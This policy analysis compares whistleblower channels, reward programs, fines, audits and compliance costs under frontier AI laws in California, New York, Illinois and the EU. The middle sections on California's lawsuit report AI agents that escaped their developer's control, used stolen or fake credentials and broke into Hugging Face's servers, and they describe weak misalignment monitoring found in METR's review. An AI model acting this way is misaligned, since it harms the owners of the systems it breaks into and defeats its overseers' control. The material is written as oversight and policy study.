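In September 2026, before New York's frontier AI law, the RAISE Act, took effect, Attorney General Letitia James urged AI workers to report unsafe or illegal practices through her office's whistleblower portal, according to FingerLakes1.com's *New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices* (2026). The portal accepts anonymous complaints, and the invitation covers any worker with relevant inside knowledge. James can't enforce the RAISE Act until 2027, but she can already pursue companies over poor data security, hacking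 and fraud. An AI agent that breaks into another company's servers could raise questions about data security and hacking.

### The AI Office's tool

The European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* is open to anyone with a professional connection to a provider of general-purpose AI models. That includes contractors, shareholders and members of management bodies, whom SB 53 does not cover. Whistleblowers can write in any official EU language, attach documents and remain anonymous. Officials can ask them follow-up questions through a secure inbox without learning their identity.

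That inbox matters because a first report is often incomplete. An official who reads that "the biology tests were wrong" needs to ask which tests, when and how, and can't do that through a one-way form. California's internal channels need something similar so that the company can send monthly updates to the person who reported.

According to *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (Pingen, 2026), the office should confirm receipt of a report within seven working days and decide within fourteen whether the case falls within its powers. It should report back on follow-up measures within three months, or six in exceptional cases. The EU's ban on retaliation did not automatically cover reports about the AI Act during the tool's first eight months, so whistleblowers had to rely mainly on secrecy.

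| | SB 53's internal channel | California's Attorney General | New York's portal | AI Office's tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who can use it | Covered employees of large frontier developers | Any employee about a violation; covered employees also about a danger | Any worker with relevant inside knowledge | Anyone with a professional connection to a provider |
| Anonymity | The company must allow it | SB 53 doesn't guarantee it | Available | Available, with two-way messages |
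| Replies | Monthly | SB 53 requires none | No public deadline | Receipt in 7 working days; feedback in 3 to 6 months |
| What the recipient can do | Fix the problem | Sue over violations | Sue over violations, including of the RAISE Act from 2027 | Investigate and fine |

The AI Office is better placed than the American states to understand technical reports, because its AI safety unit has more than 40 people, most with technical backgrounds, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. The Commission's description of the tool gives no figures for its use. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes separate complaint channels for people outside the industry and for companies that build products on someone else's model.

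### When only a few people know

An employee who reports anonymously can still be identified by what she reports. If only four people know that a model failed a safety test, a report of the failure gives the company four suspects. It can then check who opened the relevant files, who attended the relevant meetings and who had objected before. The Institute for Law & AI thinks companies will probably be able to identify people who use the internal channel, especially if only covered employees have access to it. SB 53 does not expressly forbid companies from trying to identify them.

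The number of people who know a fact also affects whether anyone reports it. Suppose each person who knows about the failed test has a 5% chance of reporting it, independently of the others. With four people, the chance of at least one report is 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19%. With 40 people, it is about 87%. A suspicious manager who guesses at random also has a 1 in 40 chance of picking the right person, instead of 1 in 4. People are more likely to report when they are less likely to be caught, so the real gap in reporting could be wider.

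*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar point about using whistleblower programs to catch countries that cheat on an AI treaty. It rates such programs as simple and ready to use, but of unclear effectiveness, because the result depends on how many people take part in a violation and how loyal they are. A company that wanted to prevent reports could restrict test results to a small, loyal group and give a respectable reason, since the restriction also protects trade secrets.

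Officials can protect a source by asking the company for a whole category of documents, such as every biology test from the past year, instead of the one file the source described. They can also wait until more people have seen the result, although this may be impossible if the company is about to release the model.

Anonymity also makes retaliation harder to prove. An employee who reports anonymously and then loses her job has to show that the report contributed to her dismissal, which is hard if the company can plausibly claim it didn't know who made it. A signed email to a manager exposes her to more risk, but it creates evidence of what the company knew and when.

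### A study of 30 whistleblowers

Research on how whistleblowers behave is scarce, partly because the best-protected ones never become known. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) is based on cases drawn at random from lists of notable whistleblowers by the Government Accountability Project, an advocacy group, and by Wikipedia. The cases run from 1978 to 2020 and come from 15 industries.

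Each case took about 90 to 180 minutes to research from interviews, press reports and academic work. The dataset has 58 fields, including the whistleblower's job, the wrongdoing, the first and last people they told, and their motives. When the evidence was unclear, Beri and Baker gave a range. For example, 17 of the 30 people certainly suffered retaliation and another three may have, so the retaliation rate is given as 57% to 67%.

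| Finding | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Worked for the organization responsible | At least 90% |
| Made a first report inside the organization | 50% |
| Made a final report to someone outside it | At least 83% |
| Had a moral motive | At least 87% |
| Had a grudge | At least 33% |
| Had a financial motive | 27% |
| Sought anonymity | 13% |
| Lost their job unjustly | 20–30% |
| Suffered harm to their career | 43–57% |
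| Doubted that anyone would act on the report | 40–83% |

The shift from internal to external reporting suggests that many whistleblowers go to their employer first and report elsewhere when little happens. That is a reason to take internal channels seriously and to make sure employees can also report outside the company. Doubt that a report would achieve anything was about as common as fear of retaliation, which appeared in 43% to 83% of cases. Better legal protection would do little for employees whose main worry is that nobody will act.

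Only four of the 30 sought anonymity. All four got it at first, but two, Chelsea Manning and Reality Winner, later lost it. Beri and Baker attribute the low figure mainly to how they found their cases, because anonymous whistleblowers seldom become famous. They also attribute it partly to stress, which may have kept people from thinking clearly about their options. The figure therefore can't show that AI employees don't want anonymous channels. Even if the 30 had been a random sample of all whistleblowers, four out of 30 would be consistent with a true share of about 5% to 30%.

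The sample also includes only whistleblowers who succeeded, leaving out reports that achieved nothing and cases in which everyone stayed silent. At least 87% of these whistleblowers had moral motives, but their silent colleagues may have felt just as strongly and been less able to afford losing their jobs. To find out what makes people report, a researcher would need to compare employees who reported with those who knew about the same wrongdoing and stayed silent. Beri looked for information on silent colleagues but found too little to publish.

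AI companies may differ from this sample too. The median organization in the study had about 38,000 employees, and the most common industries were intelligence and energy. A frontier AI company may have far fewer employees, and many of them may have large unvested shareholdings and friends at competing companies, so they could lose more by reporting, both financially and socially.

### Paying for information

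None of the four frontier AI laws pays whistleblowers. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, runs the best-known program that does. Congress created the program in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. If a person's original information leads to a successful case with more than $1 million in sanctions, the SEC pays that person between 10% and 30% of the money it collects. People can stay anonymous by reporting through a lawyer. Lawyers often work for a share of the award, which helps employees who couldn't otherwise afford legal advice.

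In fiscal year 2024, the SEC received about 24,980 tips and made awards to 47 people, roughly one for every 530 tips. This ratio is only a rough guide because cases take years and most of the awards were for earlier tips. The whistleblower program had brought in more than $4 billion in penalties by 2023, according to Beri and Baker, but some of that money would probably have come in without it, since the SEC could have found some of the frauds itself and some employees would have reported without a reward.

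In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales compared industries with and without rewards, using 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004, before the SEC program existed. Health care employees could earn rewards under the False Claims Act, which lets a private person sue a company for cheating the government and keep part of the money. Employees exposed 41% of the health care frauds, compared with 14% in other industries. Health care differs from other industries in more than its rewards, but a gap that large is hard to explain without them. Of the employees whose names became public, 82% said they had been fired, had quit under pressure or had seen their duties change significantly.

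A later study, *Cash-for-Information Whistleblower Programs* by Aiyesha Dey, Jonas Heese and Gerardo Pérez-Cavazos (2021), examined the effects of court rulings that raised the expected rewards under the False Claims Act. Employees filed more lawsuits. The government investigated for longer and joined a larger share of the cases, and a larger share settled. This suggests that higher rewards did not mainly attract worthless claims, which the government would have been less likely to join.

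Rewards may also prevent wrongdoing, because executives know that any colleague could profit from exposing them. In *Did the Dodd-Frank Whistleblower Provision Deter Accounting Fraud?*, Philip Berger and Heemin Lee (2022) compared companies where the SEC program introduced whistleblower rewards with companies where state laws already offered them. Accounting fraud became less likely at the companies where rewards were new. This is the most encouraging result for AI, because an AI law has to prevent a catastrophe to be of much use. But accounting fraud has a settled legal definition, and breaking the vaguer promises in safety frameworks does not.

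### What a reward would be worth at an AI company

If a program pays whistleblowers a share of fines, the size of the fine limits the reward. The table applies the SEC's percentages to the largest possible fine under each law.

| Law | Largest fine | 10% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, one violation | $1 million | $100,000 | $300,000 |
| New York or Illinois, one repeat violation | $3 million | $300,000 | $900,000 |
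| EU AI Act, for a company with €10 billion in turnover | €300 million | €30 million | €90 million |

A 30% reward on SB 53's maximum fine of $1 million per violation would pay an employee $300,000, about 15% of the nearly $2 million in equity that Daniel Kokotajlo put at risk at OpenAI. The state would have to prove seven violations and win the maximum fine for each before the reward exceeded $2 million. If California copied the SEC's rules exactly, a single violation would earn the employee nothing, because the SEC pays only when sanctions exceed $1 million.

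An employee also has to consider how likely each outcome is. Suppose she has a 25% chance of losing $2 million in equity and a 20% chance that her report leads to a fine. Her expected loss is $500,000, so she would need a reward of $2.5 million to break even. If the reward is 30% of the fines, they would have to total about $8.3 million, which would take nine violations fined at the maximum. This leaves out her salary, her legal costs and the years she might wait for payment.

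Beri and Baker suggest paying AI whistleblowers more than 30% of the fine, unless fines are high enough for a smaller share to suffice. They argue that both the gains from breaking the rules and how much whistleblowers stand to lose are unusually high in AI. But even the whole fine under SB 53 would be only half of Kokotajlo's equity, and they recommend keeping rewards below the fine. Otherwise a company and an employee could agree to break the law, report it, and split the part of the reward left after paying the fine. A useful reward under SB 53 would therefore need either higher fines or a separate source of money, such as a fund that replaces the equity a whistleblower loses.

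Rewards based on fines would also exclude the warnings that SB 53 protects most carefully. If a covered employee reports a catastrophic danger that breaks no law, there is no fine to share. Yet the same program would pay someone for reporting a minor violation, such as a company publishing its framework a week late.

Some AI employees may already qualify for the SEC program. If a company misleads investors about safety, an employee can report that as a securities violation and could earn up to $3 million on a $10 million sanction. The potential reward gives her a strong reason to describe a safety problem as investor fraud and report it to a financial regulator, which may not be the agency best able to judge it.

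### False tips and other objections

The usual objection to rewards is that they attract false or opportunistic tips, and the SEC's figures give this some support. According to the commission's report for 2024, two people submitted more than 14,000 of that year's tips, over half the total. Those tips take up staff time, but a regulator can separate two prolific senders' tips from the rest fairly easily. The SEC can also permanently bar people who repeatedly file frivolous claims for awards.

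Beri and Baker argue that the number of false tips matters less than how often they lead to a penalty. Suppose a company that breaks the law has a 30% chance of a $1 million fine and a company that obeys it has a 1% chance. Obeying the law saves an average of $290,000 in fines. If false tips raise the law-abiding company's risk to 20%, obeying saves only $100,000, so companies have much less reason to do it. Rewards would therefore be harmful as well as expensive if the regulator couldn't tell good reports from bad ones.

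Companies also fear that employees will skip internal channels, or wait for a small problem to grow so that they get a larger award. To address this, the SEC gives an employee who reports internally first 120 days to come to it and still be treated as having reported on the earlier date, and it can reduce an award for unreasonable delay. The SEC has repeatedly reported that most award winners who worked for the company had raised the problem internally or knew that a supervisor was already aware of it. An AI law could copy these rules, though 120 days is a long time when a company releases a new model every few months.

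Another concern is that payment could weaken people's moral reasons for reporting. Experiments on this have had mixed results, according to a review that Beri and Baker cite. They also cite a study of 26 whistleblowers in the pharmaceutical industry, who stood to receive 15% to 25% of the money recovered but still gave integrity, justice and altruism as their main motives. People have obvious reasons to describe themselves that way, but there is little sign that rewards deter principled people from reporting.

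Deciding who should qualify for a reward is harder. Beri and Baker suggest that auditors and others whose job is to find violations may not need an extra reward, and the SEC generally excludes compliance staff and internal auditors, with some exceptions. But the employees covered by California's SB 53 have similar duties, so a reward program for AI whistleblowers that copied the SEC's exclusion could deny rewards to the employees California protects best.

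Rewards could make colleagues less open with each other, which is the objection that best fits AI companies. Engineers who find a flaw need to discuss it frankly, often in writing, and executives may allow less of this if any participant could earn a reward by giving the transcript to a regulator. They might also share test results with fewer people, so fewer employees could notice a danger, and those who did would be easier to identify. None of the studies of financial and health care fraud shows how large this effect would be in a research organization.

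New York City may be the first to test rewards for AI whistleblowers. In September 2026 the City Council's speaker, Julie Menin, proposed paying whistleblowers who report violations. The proposal is part of a package that would also require outside validation and a kill switch for AI systems sold in the city (Gioino, 2026, *New York City writes bill to rein in AI*). WNYC's *The NYC Council is tackling AI* describes the payments as a pilot and the first of their kind in the country. Rewards would probably bring in more reports, but the city would also have to get those reports to an investigator, which it often failed to do with complaints about hiring algorithms.

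## Checking what companies say and penalising breaches

A company that breaks a frontier AI law faces consequences only if someone notices and someone with legal authority acts. In California, the one who notices and the one who can act are usually different people. Employees, journalists and watchdog groups can find a breach of SB 53, but only the Attorney General can ask a court to fine the company. In Europe, the AI Office can look for breaches itself, and the European Commission can impose the fine.

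### Who can investigate

Under SB 53, a large frontier developer can be fined up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, if it fails to publish or send a required document, makes a false statement the law prohibits, fails to report a critical safety incident, or doesn't follow its own safety framework. The law doesn't require anyone to check routinely whether a company ran the tests it described. Cal OES reads incident reports and risk summaries but can't fine anyone. The Attorney General can demand documents, but in practice somebody usually has to give the office a reason to look.

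Few figures on California's capacity are public. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* that opened California's lawsuit against OpenAI in November 2026 lists eight lawyers besides Attorney General Rob Bonta. Cal OES now employs Michael Chen, one of the 13 people who wrote the Carnegie guide to SB 53 with Singer and Ziosi. New York's new office will at least have its own funding, because large developers must cover its costs.

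The AI Office has had much stronger powers since 2 August 2026. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, describes them as a sequence:

1. The office can demand technical documentation, summaries of training data, model reports and other evidence of compliance.
2. If the documents are not enough, or if its scientific panel warns of a systemic risk, it can test the model. It can appoint independent experts to do this and require access to the model and its source code.
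3. If it finds a breach or a serious systemic risk, it can require the company to reduce the risk, restrict the model, or withdraw it from the European market.

The Commission can fine a company that refuses to provide documents or access. It can also accept a company's promises to reduce a systemic risk, make them legally binding and close the matter.

Regulators with the power to test a model could settle some disputes that they can't settle from documents. In February 2026, OpenAI said its tests had not shown that GPT-5.3-Codex could work independently for long periods, and outsiders had no way to check. The AI Office could now run its own test on such a model. California's Attorney General could demand OpenAI's results, but SB 53 doesn't give the state a right to test models.

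The AI Office has a small staff for this work. About 40 of its 140 people are in the unit that evaluates the most advanced models, according to Agence Europe. The Next Web reports that five members of the European Parliament warned the Commission in May that the office had too few resources for its tasks. A report by the think tank Pour Demain, cited by Christoph, recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. Before August, the office and its outside evaluators also struggled to get access to some models, including Anthropic's Mythos. The office can now compel access, but it still needs staff with the expertise to use it.

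The office's first investigations, of OpenAI and Anthropic, followed incidents at both companies. The Commission's record under the Digital Services Act, its law on large online platforms, suggests that a fine could take years. The main duties for the largest platforms took effect in August 2023. The Commission opened proceedings against X within months but did not impose its first fine, €120 million on X, until December 2025. An AI developer might release several generations of models in that time.

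Christoph argues that the early proceedings led platforms that had treated compliance as a formality to take it seriously long before any fine. He suggests that the AI Office send information requests to every company that has signed the Code of Practice, without waiting for something to go wrong. That would make checks routine, which SB 53 does not do.

### What a fine is worth

Economists commonly estimate how well a fine deters by multiplying it by the chance that a company will have to pay it. The approach goes back to Gary Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1968):

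expected penalty = chance of getting caught and penalized × fine

A company that cared only about money would break a rule whenever the gain exceeded the expected penalty. The chance of a penalty is usually low because several things have to happen first. Suppose outsiders notice 30% of breaches, the Attorney General sues over half of those, and the state wins 70% of its lawsuits. The chance of a penalty is then 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.7, or about 10%. These percentages are illustrative, since nobody has measured the real ones.

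Suppose also that a company skips an outside test it promised in its safety framework, and that releasing the model sooner earns it an extra 0.1% of its annual revenue. The table compares a company that has just passed SB 53's $500 million threshold with one that has a hundred times the revenue. It treats a euro as worth a dollar.

| | $500 million in revenue | $50 billion in revenue |
|---|---|---|
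| Gain from skipping the test | $500,000 | $50 million |
| **California:** largest fine for one violation | $1 million | $1 million |
| Expected penalty at a 10% chance | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Chance of a penalty needed to cancel the gain | 50% | Impossible, even at 100% |
| **EU:** largest fine | $15 million | $1.5 billion |
| Expected penalty at a 10% chance | $1.5 million | $150 million |
| Chance of a penalty needed to cancel the gain | 3.3% | 3.3% |

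California's fine could work against the smaller company if the state caught and penalized half of all breaches. Even a certain fine would recover only 2% of the larger company's gain. To recover all of it, the state would have to prove 50 violations and win the maximum fine for each, and SB 53 doesn't specify how to count violations. If a company promised weekly checks of its monitoring system and skipped them for a year, a court might find one violation or 52.

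The European figures assume the largest possible fine, which regulators seldom impose. If the Commission set fines at a tenth of the maximum, the expected penalties would fall to $150,000 and $15 million, and both companies would profit from skipping the test.

Fines can also be too small for the harm they are meant to prevent. Suppose the skipped test raises the chance of a $1 billion accident by one percentage point. The expected harm is $10 million. If the chance of a penalty is 10%, the fine would have to be $100 million for the company to pay that much on average. California's maximum is a hundredth of that. The EU's is high enough for the larger company but far too low for the smaller one, whose model could do just as much damage. Setting fines as a share of revenue makes them significant for large companies, but it doesn't account for how much harm a breach could cause.

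### What the calculation leaves out

Some companies obey the law because they think they should, or because their staff would object if they didn't. A state lawsuit also hurts a company more than the fine alone. Executives have to testify, internal emails may become public, and a government department or bank may decide to buy from someone else. For the smaller company in the table, losing one $20 million contract would cost 20 times California's maximum fine. But customers have less reason to leave when the danger is mainly to other people.

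Other plaintiffs may use the same facts. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026 over ChatGPT's safety, seeking up to $10,000 per violation, as PPC Land (2026) reported. On 12 November, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under California's general law on business practices. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) cites the Hugging Face break-in and several other attacks by AI agents. These plaintiffs don't need SB 53 to sue, but a company's published promises could help them show that it misled people.

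An order to stop selling a model can cost a company more than any fine. If the larger company earned $10 billion a year from one model in Europe, two months off the market would cost it about $1.7 billion, which is more than the largest fine the Commission could impose. The AI Office can order such a withdrawal in extreme cases, but SB 53 doesn't provide for one.

### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

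California opened a formal investigation of the Hugging Face incident in September 2026. At the end of the month, it served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena, a legal demand for information. The state was also monitoring the whole industry's compliance with California laws, according to the California Attorney General's Office (*As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). On 30 September, OpenAI said it had notified 100 outside organizations about its models' "misaligned activity" (Duball, *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*).

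Bonta sued OpenAI in a state court in San Francisco on 16 November, accusing it of knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring, and of misleading the public about it (California Attorney General's Office, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026). The complaint alleges that OpenAI deliberately left out or removed protections from models it was testing, while assuring people that it strictly controlled those tests. It also alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored signs that its agents had escaped, and that it broke its own internal policies. Bonta summarised the law as "don't build or test things that can hurt people without proper safeguards" (Barmann, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*, 2026).

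The complaint includes a figure from OpenAI, which told the state that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI can hardly dispute a number it supplied, but the number is hard to interpret because the public doesn't know how many of these cases resembled the Hugging Face break-in and how many were minor.

Bonta also accuses OpenAI of obstructing his investigation by answering his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders (CyberScoop, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, 2026). If this is true, even an official with legal power to demand documents went weeks without getting a full list of incidents.

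OpenAI replied that the lawsuit appeared to single it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said in the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) that the company had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and cooperated constructively with Bonta's office. The order of events, at least, may be in dispute. According to the complaint, OpenAI claims it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. In its August report, OpenAI says it traced the activity to its own models and then told Hugging Face.

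### Why the state used older laws

On the front page of its complaint, the state cites the Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and section 3494 of the Civil Code, which lets public officials act against a *public nuisance*, something that harms a whole community. It does not cite SB 53 there. *Vinyas's Shortform* (Vinyas, 2026), a summary of the full complaint on the forum LessWrong, lists claims under these laws and none under SB 53.

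According to Vinyas, the state argues that OpenAI's unsafe testing is a public nuisance because it endangers anyone with a device connected to the internet, and that the break-ins interfered with other people's use of their property. The state also argues that OpenAI acted fraudulently, both by making misleading statements about safety and through its agents, which used stolen or fake credentials, and that it acted unfairly by developing highly capable models without safeguards to match the risk.

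These laws fit the incident better than SB 53 does. None of the claims requires 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, whereas California officials had already concluded that the break-in fell below SB 53's reporting threshold. SB 53 also excuses false statements that a company made reasonably and in good faith, while under the Unfair Competition Law the state generally needs to show only that a statement was likely to deceive people.

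The older laws also offer more remedies than SB 53, under which Bonta could seek only fines. He wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices, repay money it gained unfairly and give up the profits from those practices. The civil penalty under the Unfair Competition Law is only $2,500 per violation, and Bonta seeks it from each of the two OpenAI organizations he is suing. If a court counted 80 losses of control as 80 violations by each organization, the total would be $400,000.

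Counting each misleading statement as a violation could produce a much larger penalty. In *People v. Johnson & Johnson* (2022), a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties over the marketing of pelvic mesh implants, or $1,250 for each of roughly 240,000 violations. A small fine per violation can therefore deter a large company if the law lets a court count every misleading message.

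The lawsuit suggests that SB 53 added little to California's power to respond to the best-known AI incident of the law's first year. The state learned about the break-in from public announcements and had to request details by subpoena. SB 53 may still have helped indirectly. Bonta accuses OpenAI of breaking its own policies and misleading the public, and the law makes companies put their promises in writing, which gives the state more to check their conduct against.

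The absence of an SB 53 claim also doesn't show that OpenAI complied with the law. The state's lawyers may have preferred laws that courts have interpreted for decades to one that no court has tested. The state could still try to add an SB 53 claim later, including one based on the Midas Project's complaints, or bring a separate case.

A court case may take too long to affect the models that prompted it. Garrett Baker, replying to Vinyas, doubts that California's case will matter in time unless the state asks for a preliminary injunction, a court order that applies before trial. Vinyas finds the changes California wants rather vague. Some other states suing OpenAI have made more specific demands, such as a halt to new models until outside experts have verified the safeguards.

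### What an audit could add

Of the four frontier AI laws, only Illinois's requires an independent audit, starting in January 2028. California has begun to regulate auditors, but SB 53 does not require AI developers to hire them. On 9 September 2026, Governor Newsom signed SB 813, which sets criteria for designating independent AI verification organizations, and AB 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that the registry must exist by 1 January 2029, and that from then on only registered auditors may assess the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law.

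Newsom's office described the two laws as the first of their kind, though WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) counts California as the third state with such a system, after Connecticut and Virginia. OpenAI supported both laws. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, objected that California was creating its own auditing rules while national and international standards were still developing. The objection has some merit, because the first mandatory audits in Illinois are due a year before California's registry has to open, and an auditor could qualify in one state but not the other.

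Federal policy relies on companies' promises. In September, leading developers agreed with the White House on a nonbinding framework that includes independent auditing. OpenAI's Chris Lehane said the companies would have to make their commitments "more specific", according to Duball.

The most detailed proposal for such audits is *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), by Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, and colleagues. They argue that publishing more documents can't solve the problem, because many important details are legitimately secret and take expertise to interpret. They propose that outside experts get secure access to unpublished information, verify a company's claims and judge its practices against relevant standards.

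Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance, ranging from a time-limited audit of particular systems to continuous verification designed to work even if the company tries to deceive its auditors. Stating which level an audit meets would help readers, since "independently audited" could otherwise mean anything from a week of interviews to a year of unrestricted access.

An Illinois audit will be much narrower than the kind Brundage and colleagues describe, because the auditor will check whether a company has done what the law and its own framework require. A company that promised only "appropriate" safeguards might easily pass, but it could fail the broader audit if its safeguards fell short of an outside standard.

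### METR's review of Anthropic

Anthropic concluded in a risk report that, as of July 2026, there was a low risk of its models causing a catastrophe through misalignment, meaning that they pursue aims their developer did not intend. METR, an outside nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined the case for that conclusion and published its own assessment on 20 October.

METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but it based this mainly on the limits of what the models could do, and gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. If a model is safe mostly because it isn't capable enough to cause a disaster, each improvement makes its safety less certain, so METR's agreement may not apply to the next model.

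METR was much more critical of the evidence. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. A critic of disclosure laws could fairly point out that Anthropic had published a detailed report with a probably correct conclusion, but still hadn't shown that its methods worked.

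Anthropic had also left some examples out of the public version. METR saw them and concluded that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who read only the published report could therefore have overestimated the monitoring, even if every sentence in the report was true. SB 53 doesn't give outsiders the right to see what a company has redacted, and METR saw the examples only because Anthropic chose to show them.

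### Assessors who work inside the companies

Anthropic announced on 15 October that six staff from METR, an outside evaluator, would have access similar to an employee's. It compared them to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other outside evaluators see less and have more limited rights to publish.

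OpenAI followed in mid-November with agreements covering METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication delays.

Embedded assessors can ask follow-up questions, talk to engineers and notice things nobody thought to write down. An assessor who spoke to several teams at OpenAI might have connected the warning signs before the Hugging Face break-in.

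The comparison with bank examiners is only partly accurate, because examiners work for a government agency that can order a bank to change its practices or punish it. METR can publish a critical report, but it can't stop a release or impose a fine. None of the four frontier AI laws requires Anthropic or OpenAI to keep these arrangements, so either company could let them lapse if the findings became too uncomfortable, although people would probably notice.

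How much limits on publication matter depends on what the company removes. METR couldn't share the examples Anthropic withheld, but it could tell readers that those examples had lowered its opinion of the monitoring, which was the most useful part. Redacting such a conclusion would defeat the purpose of the arrangement. Delays can also do a lot of damage, because the industry releases models every few months and a warning about a model is much less useful once the company has replaced it.

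### Objections to audits

One practical objection is that too few people can do this work. Christoph describes the pool of independent evaluators qualified to assess frontier models as even smaller than the AI Office's own staff. The EU Code of Practice excuses a company from outside evaluation if it has searched for a qualified evaluator and failed to find one. METR is embedded at both Anthropic and OpenAI, so problems that its methods miss could go undetected at two of the leading developers.

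The Carnegie guide to SB 53 is another sign of how small the field is. Of its 13 writers, Chen went to Cal OES, another has joined Anthropic, and a third works at Transluce. If governments required audits at every frontier developer now, auditors would have to hire from the companies they audit, and the companies would try to hire those people back. Mandatory audits might eventually ease the shortage of auditors by creating steady demand, but the first few years of reports could be poor.

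Auditors may also go easy on the companies that pay them. The best evidence comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories used to choose and pay their own auditors. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan reported on an experiment with 473 factories. Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulate pollution, when in fact 59% did.

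The researchers assigned auditors at random to about half of the factories, paid them from a central fund and had other people repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory complied. The factories also reduced their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show which mattered most, but it does show that the same kind of audit can be nearly worthless or quite useful, depending on who chooses, pays and checks the auditor.

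AI auditors depend on developers for permission to see their models as well as for money, so even an unpaid evaluator might hesitate to publish something that could end the relationship. Employees may also be careful about what they tell auditors, since one of the three safety researchers OpenAI fired in the autumn had been its contact for outside evaluators. Whatever the reason for the firings, auditors learn less if employees fear losing their jobs for answering candidly.

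A government could reduce this dependence by copying parts of the Gujarat experiment. Developers could pay into a common fund, and a state agency could choose the auditor and occasionally have a second team repeat the work. Assigning auditors at random would be harder in AI because few organizations are qualified.

Companies have a strong argument that audits create security risks. An auditor might need to see model weights, details of how a model could help make a weapon, or unfixed software flaws. Each additional person with access is someone a criminal or foreign government could bribe or hack. Letting auditors work on the company's own systems reduces that risk, since they don't have to take copies away. It also lets the company control what they can open and record what they looked at.

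Security is a good reason to restrict who sees the most dangerous material, but a company can also cite it to hide an embarrassing result. An outsider who sees only a blacked-out paragraph can't tell which the company has done. A regulator who read the full text could, and the AI Office can demand that text. California's Attorney General would first have to issue a subpoena, and according to Bonta, the company's response might also be redacted.

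## What compliance costs and which companies pay

The largest developers spend very little, compared with their revenue, on the documents that frontier AI laws require. A delayed release, a leaked secret or a safety researcher who spends months on paperwork could cost them more, but researchers have measured only the delays.

### Staff time and legal review

Nobody appears to have published an estimate of what SB 53 costs companies. The California Legislature's fiscal analysis covers the state's own costs, such as the Labor Commissioner's work on whistleblower complaints.

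The only available estimate of the cost of complying with the RAISE Act comes from language models. Rinehart (2025), in *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic*, asked leading models to read the bill and estimate how many hours a frontier developer would need to comply. The estimates ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and from 280 to 1,600 in each later year. At $400 an hour, the first year would cost between $428,000 and $1.1 million.

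These figures are modest, even though Rinehart opposed the bill. They may be too high for the final law, because he was describing a June 2025 draft that included third-party audits, which New York later dropped. But the figures are the models' guesses, and the disagreement between them shows how little information the models had. AEI's *How much might AI legislation cost in the US*, which used the same method on other rules, calls compliance estimates "notoriously unreliable".

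The EU Code of Practice has no official cost estimate either. According to *How to Comply With the EU's AI Act*, the Code only describes assessing and reducing systemic risks as worth a "significant investment of time and resources". The closest substitute is The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023), which used public salary data, interviews and costs from other regulated industries. For a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP, it assumed that five extra people on San Francisco salaries would spend three months on internal tests. It assumed that more powerful models would take longer to test.

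| Cost per model | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal tests | €363,000 | €483,000 | €644,000 |
| Outside tests | €101,000 | €138,000 | €410,000 |
| Documents and quality management | €360,000 | €360,000 | €360,000 |
| Total | €824,000 | €981,000 | €1.41 million |
| Share of the investment in the model | 1.34% | 0.42% | 0.07% |

The Future Society wanted stricter rules, and its method makes compliance look like a smaller share of the investment in a model. It counts the full price of the chips in that investment, although a developer can reuse them for the next model. It also estimated the cost of complying with a European Parliament draft, since the final Act and the Code did not yet exist. But its conclusion would hold even if the estimate were far too low. If the true cost were ten times as high, bringing a 10²⁶ FLOP model into compliance would cost €14 million.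 *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) puts the cost of training programs for the 2026 generation of frontier models in the hundreds of millions of dollars.

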